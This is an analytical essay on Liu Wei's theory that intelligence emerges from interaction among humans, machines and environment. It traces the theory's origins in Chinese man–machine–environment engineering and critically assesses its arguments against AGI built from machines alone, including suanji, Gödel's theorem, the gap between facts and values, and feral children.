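# Liu Wei's theory of human–machine–environment system intelligence (人机环境系统智能)

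## Who Liu Wei is and what he claims

Liu Wei (刘伟) works in human factors, the study of how people operate equipment and cope with the conditions around it. In his theory of human–machine–environment system intelligence (人机环境系统智能), he claims that intelligence arises when people, machines and their surroundings interact, and that no machine has it on its own. He uses the theory to argue that improving machines alone will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can take on any task a person can.

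Liu earned his doctorate in man–machine–environment system engineering at Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (Beihang). He directs the Human-Machine Interaction and Cognitive Engineering Laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and has been a visiting scholar at Cambridge. In *Integrated Human-Machine Intelligence*, Liu (2023) dates his doubts about the current wave of AI to his return in October 2013. He feared that machine learning would hold back the study of intelligence, though he did not deny that it was useful. A biography on Everand, an e-book service, also lists posts in an AI expert group at Tsinghua University and in the China Association of Command-and-Control, which may explain why so many of his examples come from military command.

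### The definition

Liu (2026) states the theory most compactly in *关于智能的思考* (*Thoughts on intelligence*), a seven-page commentary. He defines intelligence as an adaptive ability that emerges through interaction within the human–machine–environment system. Its core function is to process information to respond to a changing environment, optimise goals and solve problems.

In the 2023 book, Liu distinguishes "ability" (能力) from function, which he defines as the useful effect of a lifeless thing such as a hammer, car or robot. An ability belongs to something that takes the initiative in pursuing a goal. As for "adaptive", Liu had already described the ability to adapt to changes as "exactly what AI lacks" in a December 2022 newspaper article, *Understanding Human-Machine Intelligence* (Liu, 2022).

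Adaptation alone, though, is not enough for human intelligence, even for Liu. He grants that children who grow up among wolves adapt, since they learn the pack's signals and avoid harm. But he denies that they have human intelligence, because they lack language, abstract thought and a grasp of social rules. His short definition therefore needs these further conditions to describe human intelligence as he means it.

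A property is "emergent" if a whole has it because of how its parts interact, and no part has it separately. In a traffic jam, for example, one driver on a busy motorway touches the brake, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and some way back the traffic stands still. The jam then drifts backwards along the road while every driver in it is trying to go forwards. No car contains the jam, which depends on the cars, the drivers' reactions and the width of the road together. A system's emergent intelligence differs from a jam in that the system's members can also have some intelligence of their own, as the people in a good team usually do.

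Liu then lists three levels of intelligence:

- human cognition and decision, such as reasoning and creating
- machine computation and execution, such as running algorithms and processing data
- the "system wisdom" that forms when people couple with machines and surroundings, as in teamwork or a smart traffic network

He calls the human level an ability and the machine level a function (功能). If the distinction from the 2023 book still holds, machine execution is a level of intelligence but not an ability, even though he has just defined intelligence as an ability. Liu does not comment on this. He also gives no scale or test for the system level, so a reader cannot tell from the definition alone whether one traffic network has more system-level intelligence than another.

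The definition also includes the environment twice, as part of the system in which intelligence emerges and as what that system responds to. An engineer can accept this, since a road surface affects how a car handles and also determines the problem the driver has to solve. But it makes it awkward to say which things have the intelligence, because the environment is both part of what has it and part of the task.

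Across these levels, Liu also distinguishes computation, which is the rule-based processing of facts, from suanji (算计), which is purposeful judgement under uncertainty. He relates both to situation awareness, the engineering term for knowing what is happening in one's surroundings and what is likely to happen next.

### How the formulation grew

The environment was already in the name of Liu's doctoral subject, although the titles of his books suggest that he began with people and machines and added it later. In 2016, when he was a professor of automation and head of the Beijing laboratory, he wrote in *关于人工智能若干重要问题的思考* ("On Some Important Issues about Artificial Intelligence") that computing in AI should be the joint result of the outside environment, the machine and the human's cognitive apparatus, and that all three are indispensable.

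That claim was narrower than the later one, because it concerned how AI technology ought to compute and left open what intelligence in general is. Liu was also more hopeful then about strong AI, meaning AI with the full range of human intelligence. He expected it to be a kind of "organic compound" of science, the arts, philosophy and religion, and he closed by hoping it would arrive soon.

The books that followed focused on humans and machines working together. *From Cambridge to Beijing* appeared in 2019 and *Human–Machine Fusion: Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (人机融合：超越人工智能) in 2021, with an English version, *Integrated Human-Machine Intelligence*, in 2023. Liu's main idea in this period, summarised in the 2022 article, was a hybrid intelligence that combines sensor data with human perception at the input, machine calculation with human cognition during processing, and the machine's result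 with a person's value judgement at the output. Elsevier advertises the English version as describing a new form of intelligence that will become the next generation of AI.

These books discuss the environment even though their titles leave it out. The English version opens with the COVID-19 epidemic. Liu observes that in 2020 the United States led the world in hardware, software and skilled people, but also in infections and deaths, and he attributes this to an imbalance in the system of "man + machine + environment". The example is weak evidence because he compares totals, which are bound to be high in a large country, and doesn't separate the effect of the imbalance from the effects of politics, health care or the age of the population. But it shows that he wanted the environment to explain how strong components can produce a poor result.

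The 2022 article went further, extending the claim from AI to intelligence itself. Liu wrote that intelligence is the product of interaction among "humans, objects and environmental systems", not of the brain or human beings themselves. He explained the three components by saying that real intelligence has always involved people, objects and an environment, and that man-made machines gradually replaced the objects as technology developed. He says in the 2023 book that people who used stones, sticks and fire already had intelligence. The theory in its general form would apply to them without any machine.

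In 2024 Liu Wei published, with Tan Wenhui and Liu Xin, *Human–Machine–Environment System Intelligence: Beyond Human–Machine Fusion* (人机环境系统智能：超越人机融合). The subtitle proposes going beyond human–machine fusion, whereas in 2021 he had proposed going beyond artificial intelligence. He likely moved the environment into the title because of a view he stated in the 2022 article, that the whole human–machine–environment system determines people's awareness and behaviour. If he is right, a study of only the human and the machine misses part of the cause. This link is an inference, since the article is older than the title.

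Two papers from 2024 use ecological terms. In *通用人工智能的现实困境* ("The Practical Predicament of AGI"), Liu said that AGI should develop toward an ecology of people, machines and surroundings. In *Intelligence that spans disciplines, fields, cultures, and civilizations*, Liu, Zou Yangyang and Sun Weiyi called intelligence itself "a systematic and ecological concept". They also wrote that different agents have different types of intelligence, and counted deep learning as an advanced type. This is an ordinary way of speaking, but it attributes intelligence to individual agents, whereas the 2022 article had attributed it only to the interaction.

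A book from Tsinghua University Press followed in 2025, with a subtitle about the possibility of surpassing human intelligence. Its fifth chapter, *人机环境系统智能*, is closer to a design manual. The designer works out what people, machines and surroundings each contribute, sets the goals, assigns roles, and then plans the human–machine, machine–environment and human–environment links. The chapter also gives a four-stage history of hybrid intelligence. People and computers first do separate tasks through a simple interface, then combine their strengths, then fuse into a new agent (neural interfaces are the example), and finally form a single agent that learns and evolves by itself. The environment has no part in any of the four stages, and the last stage is a forecast that isn't based on a working system.

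The 2026 commentary added the short definition, the word "emergent" and the list of levels. Liu, Long and Ma (2026) go further in *人机环智能边界下的超级智能* ("Superintelligence within the Human-Machine-Environment Intelligence Boundary"), locating the essence of superintelligence in a "system-level self" that human, machine and environment generate together. That claim would need its own argument, because it is much stronger than the fairly modest claim that an ability can emerge from interaction, as plausibly happens in teams and markets.

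### Three readings of the claim

Liu's central sentence can mean at least three things, and he moves between them without notice.

The formative reading is that intelligence develops only through interaction with other people and with surroundings. Liu defends this reading in the 2026 commentary, where he writes that true human intelligence is "the product of social interaction". He appeals to the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children build up their concepts by acting on the world and adjusting to it, and to Lev Vygotsky, who held that children take in language and other social tools from adults. His main evidence is the wolf children, but he names no particular child, and the source he cites for the passage is a survey of cognitive architectures, which are software models of the mind. Such cases are also hard to interpret, because a child who grew up without people may also have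 been ill, malnourished or impaired from birth.

Studies of child development would be better evidence for the formative reading. They could show what children fail to learn without conversation or schooling, and how much they recover when they get it. The reading is probably true of people in some form, but it is a weak argument against AI. Developers train language models on an enormous record of human interaction, so a defender of AI could say they have the required history at second hand. Liu would have to explain why learning from that record is not enough.

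On the performance reading, the theory claims that people and machines together do better than either alone. Liu relies on this claim when he recommends making full use of the "complementary strengths between human and machine", and again in 2026, when he warns that data processing alone fails in complex and uncertain situations while intuition alone leads to misjudgement. An experimenter can test the claim directly by giving the same task to people, to machines and to people working with machines, then checking whether the mixed group beats the better of the other two, not just the people. The answer may differ between tasks and may change as machines improve, so a result from 2021 is weak evidence about 2026. To test the full theory, the experimenter would also have to vary the environment, for instance the time pressure or the quality of the information, and see whether the advantage remains.

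On the boldest reading, the constitutive one, intelligence belongs to the whole system and not to any part of it. Liu states this almost outright in the 2022 article, and in 2026 he repeats that intelligence is neither an isolated product of the brain nor "an inherent attribute of human beings themselves". He draws this conclusion directly from the wolf children, with a "therefore", and supports it with Marx's remark that the human essence is the ensemble of social relations. The conclusion does not follow, because needing other people to acquire an ability does not make them a lasting part of it, just as a woman who learned arithmetic at school can later do sums alone.

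Liu could answer that a person is never really alone, since she carries her language and schooling with her and is always in some environment. That is true, but it makes the claim apply to everything that acts. Salt needs a suitable liquid to dissolve, yet chemists still count solubility among the properties of salt. Intelligence may likewise need surroundings to show itself and still belong to the person who has it.

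Experiments can give only indirect evidence about the constitutive reading. One could keep a person or a machine the same and change its partners and setting many times. If the ability persists through these changes, there is good reason to attribute it to that person or machine. If it collapses with every change, it more plausibly belongs to the whole system. This test works only if Liu says in advance what results would count against his view, because otherwise he can always describe each new setting as a new system with its own intelligence.

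His own texts also contain statements that are in tension with this. Liu writes in the 2023 preface that "only humans can produce actual abilities," and in the next sentence he concludes that artificial intelligence is a product of interaction among people, machines and environments. The 2026 commentary similarly counts human cognition and machine execution as levels of intelligence, then denies that intelligence is inherent in humans.

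There are two ways to reconcile these statements. "Inherent" (固有) may mean inborn, in which case Liu is saying that people acquire their intelligence. This reading removes the conflict but also gives up the constitutive claim. Or the levels may be aspects of one system, so that human thinking counts as intelligence only as a working part of the whole. This second reading keeps the constitutive claim but fits poorly with a later passage, in which Liu lists the individual human being, alongside groups and human–machine–environment systems, among the complex systems that balance logic against intuition. An individual who strikes that balance seems intelligent in her own right. The first reading therefore fits the commentary better, and on that reading the commentary's argument shows at most that people need others to become intelligent.

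## The engineering research behind the theory

Liu took the three parts of his theory from man–machine–environment system engineering, the field in which he earned his doctorate. Engineers in this field study people, equipment and working conditions together, mainly to make work safer and cheaper. They were not trying to explain intelligence, so their results support some readings of Liu's claim much better than others.

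### Man–machine–environment system engineering

Long Shengzhao founded the discipline in China in 1981. He is a former director of the ergonomics laboratory at China's astronaut centre, according to the biography on Bokus' page for *Man-Machine-Environment System Engineering*. In 1982 he proposed a model of how a human operator controls a machine. It used fuzzy mathematics, in which a statement such as "the cabin is warm" can be partly true. The need to include the environment is easy to see in spaceflight, where heat, vibration or bad air can disable a crew even if their controls work perfectly.

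Long had the support of Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer who returned from the United States in the 1950s and helped establish Chinese cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Qian was already combining engineering with the study of society. The MIT Press Reader's *Five Moments in the History of Chinese Cybernetics* describes a laboratory, run on his principles, that drew a third of its scholars from the social sciences. In October 1993 he wrote to Long praising the new discipline, and its committee now marks the date of the letter as a foundation day. His support helps explain the field's standing in China, but it is not evidence for any of the field's specific claims.

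In *Man-Machine-Environment System Engineering*, the volume for the 2021 conference, Long and Dhillon define the three components narrowly. "Man" is the person at work, such as an operator or decision-maker. "Machine" is anything that person controls, from a hand tool to a computer. "Environment" means the working conditions they share, such as temperature, noise, vibration and harmful gases. The engineer looks for the safest, most efficient and most economical combination of the three.

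These goals can conflict. A thicker cab wall lets a driver hear warnings over the engine but adds weight and cost, so the best wall considered alone may not make the best vehicle. Much of the research addresses practical problems like this. The topics in Long and Dhillon's volume for the 2017 conference include the shape of a handsaw handle, astronauts' errors in manual docking, the noise inside a special vehicle and the way an aircraft display shows the range to a target.

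Liu's university, Beihang, came to the subject through work on aircraft. *Department of Human Machine and Environment Engineering* (2011) traces the department to a 1959 "high-altitude facility" and says that in 1990 it became the first in China able to grant doctorates in the field.

Liu keeps the three components but defines them more broadly. In the 2023 book, Liu counts both nature and society as environment, which makes the environment far harder to measure than noise or temperature. At a conference that Shanghai Maritime University helped to organise, Chen Weijiong presented a model that added management and safety culture to the three components.

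The larger change is in the system's purpose. Long's engineers can find the best combination of driver, cab and road without attributing intelligence to that combination. Their work therefore fits the performance reading, that people and machines do better together, but offers little support for the constitutive reading, that intelligence belongs only to the whole system.

### Chinese proposals for hybrid systems

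Chen Ying and Lu Yongxiang (1995) came closer to Liu's position. In *人机一体化系统科学与技术* ("The Humachine System"), they called for systems in which people and machines perceive, decide and work as equal partners, each doing what it does best. They expected such systems to exceed human ability, and wrote that pursuing "pure" computer intelligence within them was pointless. They also quoted Qian's 1991 remark that research should concern intelligent systems combining people with machines, and should not exclude the people.

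Chen and Lu divided the work into six levels:

- structure and composition
- perception and operation
- communication and interface
- decision and cooperation
- function and benefit
- openness and environment

They listed traffic dispatching among the applications. They considered people the most flexible part of a system and also its weakest link, because people make mistakes. The paper sets out a research programme and contains no experiment.

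Chen and Lu drew on the work of Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, American researchers who built AI from large stores of explicit knowledge. In 1991 Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted that people and computers would work together so smoothly that it would hardly matter which of them had a given skill, and that the system's intelligence would be the product of this cooperation. This is close to Liu's constitutive claim, even though Lenat and Feigenbaum were trying to make computers themselves intelligent. Someone can therefore see intelligence as a joint product without being pessimistic about machines.

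The same is true of later Chinese work. Zheng, Liu and Ren (2017), in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*, argue that no machine, however intelligent, can completely replace people, because human life is uncertain and its problems are open-ended. As remedies, they describe keeping a person in the loop and building a model of human cognition into a machine-learning system. A system of the second kind could run with nobody present and still count as hybrid. Liu Wei's theory requires an actual person, because he holds that people supply a value judgement that machines lack.

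*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* (2025) describes fusion as an intermediate step between weak and strong AI. So Liu's colleagues in the field can accept almost all of his engineering advice and still expect machines to need less help over time.

### Cockpits and joint cognitive systems

Western researchers had also studied thinking in systems larger than one person. Edwin Hutchins, an American cognitive scientist, developed the idea of distributed cognition, in which the researcher follows information as it passes between people and their tools. His best-known short example, from 1995, is an airline cockpit preparing to land. A pilot works out the aircraft's weight and finds the card listing the safe minimum speeds for that weight. The pilots then set small movable markers at those speeds around the airspeed dial. As the aircraft slows, they compare the needle with the markers,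 so they do not have to recall the numbers.

Hutchins concluded that the cockpit has a memory for speeds, with different properties from any pilot's memory. He supported this by showing where each number is, who moves it and in what form. Liu's account of system intelligence doesn't trace a working system in this way. But even a complete trace wouldn't rule out the pilots being intelligent on their own, and Hutchins didn't need to deny that they are.

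Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who work on the safety of complex systems, treat the operator and the machine as one unit, which they call a joint cognitive system. They judge it by how well it keeps control when something disturbs the process. A nuclear plant's control room might have excellent alarms and operators but still lose control if forty alarms sound together, which is why it is useful to judge the two as a unit.

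Liu's view resembles both ideas, but there is little sign that he took it from them. None of the eleven references in his 2026 commentary is to Hutchins or to Hollnagel and Woods, and the index of the 2023 book has no entry for distributed cognition or joint cognitive systems. The index lists few authors, so the book may still mention them in passing. The idea of joint cognitive systems was available in Chinese, because Chen and Lu cited a 1993 article by Feng Shan on designing decision-support systems as joint human–machine cognitive systems.

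Other Chinese researchers openly build on this work. Xu Wei, Gao Zaifeng and Ge Liezhong (2024), in *智能时代人因科学研究的新范式取向及重点* ("New paradigms and priorities for human factors research in the intelligent era"), combine Hollnagel and Woods's ideas with a theory of situation awareness. In their model, the machine is a second cognitive agent that perceives, understands and predicts much as a person does, but the person leads the team and makes the final decision in an emergency. Gao, Zhao and colleagues, in *迈向以人为中心的人−AI 交互* ("Towards human-centred human–AI interaction"), report that studies of automated driving, aircraft cockpits and trust have tested the framework.

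### Situation awareness and its measurement

The theory of situation awareness that Xu and colleagues use is Mica Endsley's, and Liu does cite her. Endsley, an engineer who became chief scientist of the US Air Force in 2013, divides situation awareness into three levels:

1. Perception: noticing the relevant things, such as another aircraft and its height.
2. Comprehension: understanding what they mean together, for instance that the two aircraft are on crossing paths.
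3. Projection: foreseeing what comes next, here that they will be too close in two minutes.

Each level depends on the one before it, but reaching one level doesn't guarantee the next. For example, a controller can see both aircraft and miss that their paths cross. Liu summarizes the third level as "prediction and planning", which is slightly broader than Endsley's version because she places the decision after situation awareness.

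Researchers often measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They stop a simulation, blank the screens and question the operator about the situation at that instant. The questions can cover all three levels. The researchers then check the answers against the simulator's record, and the operator's score is the percentage answered correctly.

Feng Chuanyan, Wanyan Xiaoru and colleagues used this method in an experiment at Beihang, reported in *不同脑力负荷水平下的情境意识研究* ("Situation awareness at different levels of mental workload", 2020). Twenty-four participants performed a set of simultaneous flight-like tasks at low, medium and high mental workload. SAGAT scores fell significantly as the workload rose, and so did participants' ratings of their own awareness. Both measures had a moderate negative correlation with perceived workload. SAGAT scores also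 had a moderate negative correlation with an index of how widely participants' gaze was spread, but only at high workload.

This result partly supports Liu's 2022 claim that the whole system determines a person's situation awareness, since changing the task changed what people knew. Long's engineers would have expected conditions to affect awareness in this way. But each score measured one person's awareness, so the experiment leaves open whether awareness can belong to anything larger than a person.

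SAGAT is also poorly suited to testing the larger claim because it blanks the screens. A pilot who has set the speed markers and forgotten the numbers would do badly on a question about them, although the information is still in the cockpit. To measure awareness in the whole system, an experimenter would have to leave the tools in place and test whether the crew can find and use the information in time. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) approaches the experimental literature through the interaction among humans, machines and the task environment, so Liu's three-part frame is at least compatible with ordinary experimental research.

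### Deep situation awareness and positional sensemaking

Liu extends Endsley's work with the concept of "deep situation awareness", which he defines in the 2023 book as "the perception of situation awareness", a form of human–machine intelligence. He adds the trend of the whole system to Endsley's levels, along with feedback that corrects the operator's or machine's course. The idea of feedback comes from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Liu thinks machine feedback matches only simple purposeful behaviour, because people can delay, strengthen or weaken a response to suit a purpose. He calls this human version of feedback "reflection".

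He also says that deep situation awareness can "leapfrog". A well-trained operator with a clear task goes from input to action without a separate stage of conscious analysis, much as someone can walk, chat and open an umbrella at the same time. When the situation changes enough, the operator has to return to conscious analysis. This is a plausible description of expertise, but the umbrella example involves no machine, so it does little to show that the ability is shared by human and machine.

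Liu bases the leapfrog effect on "experimental simulation and on-site investigation" but reports no participants, tasks or measurements. A web search for experiments by his own group found only other teams' work. Until such data appear, the effect remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by comparing experienced and new operators on the same simulated emergency.

His most detailed model divides the Chinese term for situation awareness, 态势感知, into its four characters. "State" (态) is the current condition of things, and "trend" (势) is where they are heading. "Sense" (感) is awareness of the state, and "percept" (知) is understanding of the trend. To make these measurable, Liu represents state by salience (how much something stands out), trend by value, sense by response time, and percept by accuracy. Because awareness changes over time, he places them in a recurrent neural network, which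 carries information from earlier steps into later ones.

The proposed measures do not separate sense from percept, though, because response time and accuracy apply equally to both. An operator can be slow or wrong about the present, and quick or right about the future. Liu leaves testing the model in particular situations as the next step. His definitions also shift. In the 2025 book, he describes trend as the possibility of moving from one state to another and compares it to potential energy in physics.

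In the 2026 commentary, Liu reverses the characters within each pair to get 势态知感, translated in the English abstract as "positional sensemaking". He now uses "situation awareness" to mean an exact grasp of the current state, and assigns it to computation. Positional sensemaking means anticipating trends and adjusting to them, and he assigns it to suanji, his term for purposeful judgement. He describes intelligence as a moving balance between the two, which in a human–machine–environment system combines the machine's data processing with human value judgement.

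This changes Endsley's term considerably. Her third level, projection, is already about the future, so Liu has taken it out of situation awareness and made it half of a new pair. He had reported the third level correctly three years earlier, but the commentary does not cite her or explain the change.

### The design scheme in a traffic control room

Liu's scheme for building human–machine–environment systems combines human and machine contributions at input, during processing and at output. He also expected the division of labour to loosen. In 2022 people mostly set the direction while machines did the detailed work, but he thought machines might later guide less critical matters and people might do some of the exact work.

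A bridge can carry 4,000 vehicles an hour. At 17:55, sensors count 3,600 an hour, and the software forecasts 4,600 an hour between 18:00 and 18:30 as a football crowd leaves, and 3,400 after that. The queue would grow by 600 vehicles an hour for half an hour, reaching 300. It would then shrink at the same rate and disappear at 19:00. The queue would average 150 vehicles over that hour, for a total delay of 150 vehicle-hours.

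Someone at the stadium calls to say that the match has gone to extra time. At the input stage, the operator enters this fact, which the sensors missed, and the software moves the predicted surge half an hour later. During processing, the operator might notice that the forecast assumes all lanes are open and correct the bridge's capacity by hand, which is the kind of exact work Liu had in mind.

At the output stage, someone must choose whether to send 300 vehicles past the hospital, which would remove the queue but add two minutes to each ambulance journey. The software can calculate both effects, but Liu's scheme leaves the operator to decide how many vehicle-hours two minutes of an ambulance's time are worth.

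So the three points of combination work well as a checklist for a designer. Liu's four stages, from separate tasks to full integration, are less helpful here. In the first stage, the signals follow a timetable while the operator watches the cameras. In the second, the software proposes plans and the operator picks one. The neural interfaces of the third would add little, because the difficulties were learning about extra time and weighing the ambulances, and a faster link to the computer helps with neither. In the fourth, person and machine become a single agent, so it is unclear who makes the separate human value judgement that the 2022 scheme requires.

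The example also tests Liu's pairing of the present with computation and the future with suanji:

| | About the present | About the next hour |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 3,600 vehicles an hour on the bridge | A surge to 4,600 an hour |
| Operator | The match has gone to extra time | The crowd will leave half an hour late |

The software and the operator each deal with both the present and the future, so the division between present and future doesn't match the division between machine and human. The software forecasts as well as counts, and the operator's most useful contribution was a fact about the present.

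Liu's own examples of positional sensemaking have the same problem. He lists traffic-flow prediction, climate models used for weather warnings, and a medical system that predicts how a patient's illness will develop. Machines calculate these forecasts from data. If such forecasts count as positional sensemaking, machines can do at least some of what he assigns to suanji.

Liu could reply that forecasting only provides the input, and that positional sensemaking begins when someone adjusts a plan according to what matters. This is a better position, and it fits the choice about the ambulances. But he would then have to move his machine forecasts to the computation side, so that one half would deal with facts and the other with values. People also make value judgements about the present, such as when an operator decides which of two accidents should get the only free ambulance.

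## His argument against AGI built from machines alone

In "The Practical Predicament of AGI" (2024), Liu applies his theory to the machines that AI developers hope to build. His argument has four steps:

1. An AGI must complete unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself in the setting where it works, and act from its own values instead of being driven by data.
2. Present AI relies on data, algorithms, computing power and knowledge, which are only part of intelligence. It can only compute formally in closed settings.
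3. Open settings call for flexible and purposeful use of those same resources. People manage this through suanji, and present AI does not.
4. So the future of AGI lies in an ecology of people, machines and surroundings.

In a closed setting, such as a board game, the designer knows the rules and possible situations in advance. A busy street is an open setting because things happen there that nobody listed beforehand.

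The limits Liu describes are limits of present AI, and a later machine might not share them. He names three obstacles to AGI: the tools of mathematics and physics are incomplete, the field faces technical, biological and social bottlenecks, and facts do not match values. Further research could improve the tools and remove the bottlenecks. Similarly, when Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that nobody can model the human brain well enough to build AGI, Rapaport (2023) replied in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they had shown a practical impossibility with current mathematics, not a logical one. The mismatch of facts and values is a more serious obstacle, since more data alone would not remove it.

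It is also unclear whether Liu's ecology would pass his own test. If people supply the values, the machine still has none, and only the combination qualifies. But then a baker with a pocket calculator also qualifies, since she finds her own tasks, has her own values and can do many different jobs. Liu might accept this, as he thinks people with stones and sticks already had intelligence. But developers mean something else by AGI, so his conclusion would then no longer contradict theirs.

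Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, had already listed the three requirements (infinite tasks, self-generated tasks and a value system) in *Brain in a Vat* (2023), co-written with Ma Yuxi. In an interview reported in Yuan Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), he gave them in nearly the same words as Liu. But Zhu treats them as a specification for AGI, and he has designed an examination for it, the Tong Test, inspired by developmental tests for infants. The requirements alone therefore do not support Liu's pessimism.

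They are also hard to apply. No examiner can set unlimited tasks, and *Brain in a Vat* argues that an agent without general intelligence after N tasks will not gain it from one more. By that reasoning, a child who learns one skill at a time would never become generally intelligent. As for finding tasks, *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) describes an agent that explores a set of software tools, writes a task that uses them and adds a program to check the solution. The researchers then train an agent on these tasks. This meets the wording of Liu's requirement better than its intent, because people chose the tools and told the agent to write tasks.

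Liu was equally doubtful about the AI products of the time. In *On the Misunderstanding of Intelligence and the Construction of New Intelligence* (2024), he wrote that many users of GPT and Sora, OpenAI's video generator, were still keenly aware of what these systems lacked. He argued that this was because intelligence has many causes and dimensions, which statistical formulas or equations cannot deal with. But weather also has many causes, and forecasters simulate it with equations. The users' disappointment is also weak evidence about later systems, since AI in 2026 can do much that those products could not.

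### Computation and suanji

Liu maintains this position in the 2026 commentary, where he writes that AI researchers have studied only computation and neglected suanji, or perhaps were unable to study it.

Liu describes computation as a process whose output anyone can predict if they know the input and the rules. He describes suanji (算计) as more flexible and creative. In everyday Chinese the word suggests scheming, and Liu keeps some of this meaning. Suanji can include guessing how others will react, weighing interests and hiding one's real intentions. In the English versions of his abstracts, the term appears as "calculative rationality", "reckoning (scheming)" and "intentional calculations".

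Liu thinks intelligence involves both computation and suanji, much as light behaves as both wave and particle. Newton used computation to work out gravitation from astronomical data, but the intuition he got from the falling apple was suanji. Einstein needed a thought experiment about chasing a beam of light to arrive at relativity, and tensor equations to state it.

The Einstein example conflates two theories. The light beam belongs to special relativity, published in 1905, and the tensor equations to general relativity, which Einstein completed ten years later. Liu's general point still holds, because scientists often have an idea well before they can prove it. But the apple and the light beam led to ideas about facts and involved no value judgement, while Liu also defines suanji as the side of intelligence that deals with values.

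Suanji therefore covers several abilities, including discovering something new, judging what matters and outwitting other people, and a machine might do one of these well and another badly. A program that finds an original proof would count against Liu's argument about discovery, but it would not show whether machines can judge what matters.

One of Liu's examples is a player who starts by memorising recorded games and ends up with a feel for the board. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaGo as the first artificial neural network to beat human champions at Go. Its programmers trained it on games until it could rate positions itself, without writing out rules for judging them, which is close to what Liu means by a feel for the board. Go is a closed setting, but so is the game in his example, so an objection to AlphaGo on that ground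 would also apply to his player.

In the commentary, Liu even credits machines with suanji. He writes that a deep-learning model relies on computing power for specific tasks, but that on new and unknown tasks "its suanji" (它的算计性) shows flexible reasoning, much as a human expert uses both a manual and experience. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint about AI research. He may mean that researchers ignored suanji and their models acquired some anyway, in which case machines can have it and his argument against machine-only AGI loses its main support. Or he may mean that the models only appear to have it, in which case he needs to explain how to tell real suanji from the imitation.

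In the 2025 book, Liu further weakens the distinction between suanji and computation by allowing that in some situations suanji can itself be seen as a computing process, one that deals with more concrete data and operations. If so, the difference may be one of difficulty, and harder computations tend to become feasible over time.

### Gödel's theorem

Liu uses Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem to argue that some part of intelligence must stay beyond formal rules. As Liu puts it, any sufficiently complex axiomatic system in mathematics contains statements that nobody can prove or refute within it. This leaves out some conditions. The theorem applies to systems that are consistent, include basic arithmetic and have axioms that a program could list. Each such system has a statement of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor refute. Consistency matters because, in ordinary logic, an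 inconsistent system proves everything.

A mathematical system can also be incomplete without containing contradictions, because incompleteness only means that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved within it. Liu nevertheless uses the theorem to support a forecast that future mathematics will probably contain contradictions.

He then argues that intelligence copes with contradiction because it is open and includes suanji. His example is the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false". He says people avoid getting stuck in a loop over it because they understand the contradiction in context. A program could also avoid the loop by marking the sentence as paradoxical and moving on, and logicians have devised paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not make every other statement provable.

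Liu says mathematics is moving towards suanji, and gives non-classical logic, topology, quantum algorithms and fuzzy sets as examples. But these have exact rules. In fuzzy mathematics, for example, "the weather is rather hot" can be true to degree 0.7, and a computer can calculate with that number. This suggests that computation can deal with more vagueness than Liu allows.

John Lucas and Roger Penrose built a more direct argument on Gödel's theorem. Suppose a machine M could prove everything a human mathematician can. Gödel's method gives a sentence G that M cannot prove if M is consistent. The mathematician sees that G is true, so she can do something M cannot.

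The standard reply comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The mathematician has shown only that *if* M is consistent, then G is true, and M can prove this conditional too. To assert G outright, she would have to know that M is consistent, and she may have no way of finding that out for a machine complicated enough to match her. She may also hold inconsistent beliefs herself.

*From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* (Wang and Ma, 2023) quotes Gödel's conclusion that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whole-number solutions to equations. Liu would need to rule out the second possibility before he could conclude anything about the mind.

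Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, philosophers at Xiamen University, reply instead that neural networks can process information in parallel and may in principle achieve something like intuition. The theorem still applies, because a neural network on an ordinary computer is still running a program. But Putnam's reply is sufficient without theirs.

### Facts and values

Liu makes a better argument from the gap between facts and values. In the 2025 book, he ties computation to facts, which people can confirm or refute, and suanji to values, which depend on belief, culture and understanding. He allows for indirect connections between facts and values. For example, the judgement that killing is wrong may rest partly on the fact that people need peace and stability to survive.

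Liu is right that facts alone do not determine what matters. A surgeon's records might show that an operation adds two years of life on average and leaves most patients in pain. A patient who knows both facts still has to decide whether to have the operation.

But people do not deduce their values from facts either. They acquire them through upbringing, need and reflection, so the gap between facts and values shows only that a machine's values would also need another source, such as its designers' aims or its users' approval. Liu requires an AGI's values to be its *own*. If values instilled by others do not count, most of a child's values don't count either, which is awkward for Liu given his appeal to Marx.

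He could say that a person's values become her own once she can examine and reject what she was taught. That standard would be workable, and one could look for the same ability in a machine. Whether developers should want a machine that can reject its instructions is a separate question.

### Wolf children and the step to the system

Liu's remaining evidence concerns people, including children said to have lived with wolves, and he uses it to argue that intelligence comes from interaction. The best-known case is that of two girls, Amala and Kamala. Joseph Singh, a missionary who ran an orphanage at Midnapore in India, said he had taken them from a wolves' den in 1920. Nearly all the evidence is his account. William Ogburn and Nirmal Bose investigated in the 1950s and could not confirm the rescue, and Serge Aroles later concluded from archives that Singh had made the story up.

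Victor of Aveyron's case is better documented. He came out of the woods in southern France around 1800, and the physician Jean Itard taught him for years, but Victor learned to say only a few words. Nobody knows how long he had been alone, or whether he had a disability that led his family to abandon him.

Studies of children from Romanian institutions are much stronger evidence. Michael Rutter, Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues followed 165 children whom British families had adopted after severe deprivation. Those who left the institutions before they were six months old went on to do about as well as children adopted within Britain. Those who stayed longer had more lasting problems with attention and social behaviour, although their early cognitive impairments had mostly disappeared by young adulthood. Early care evidently matters a great deal, which supports the formative reading that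 intelligence develops only through interaction. The recovery also suggests that a child can later make up much of the development that deprivation held back.

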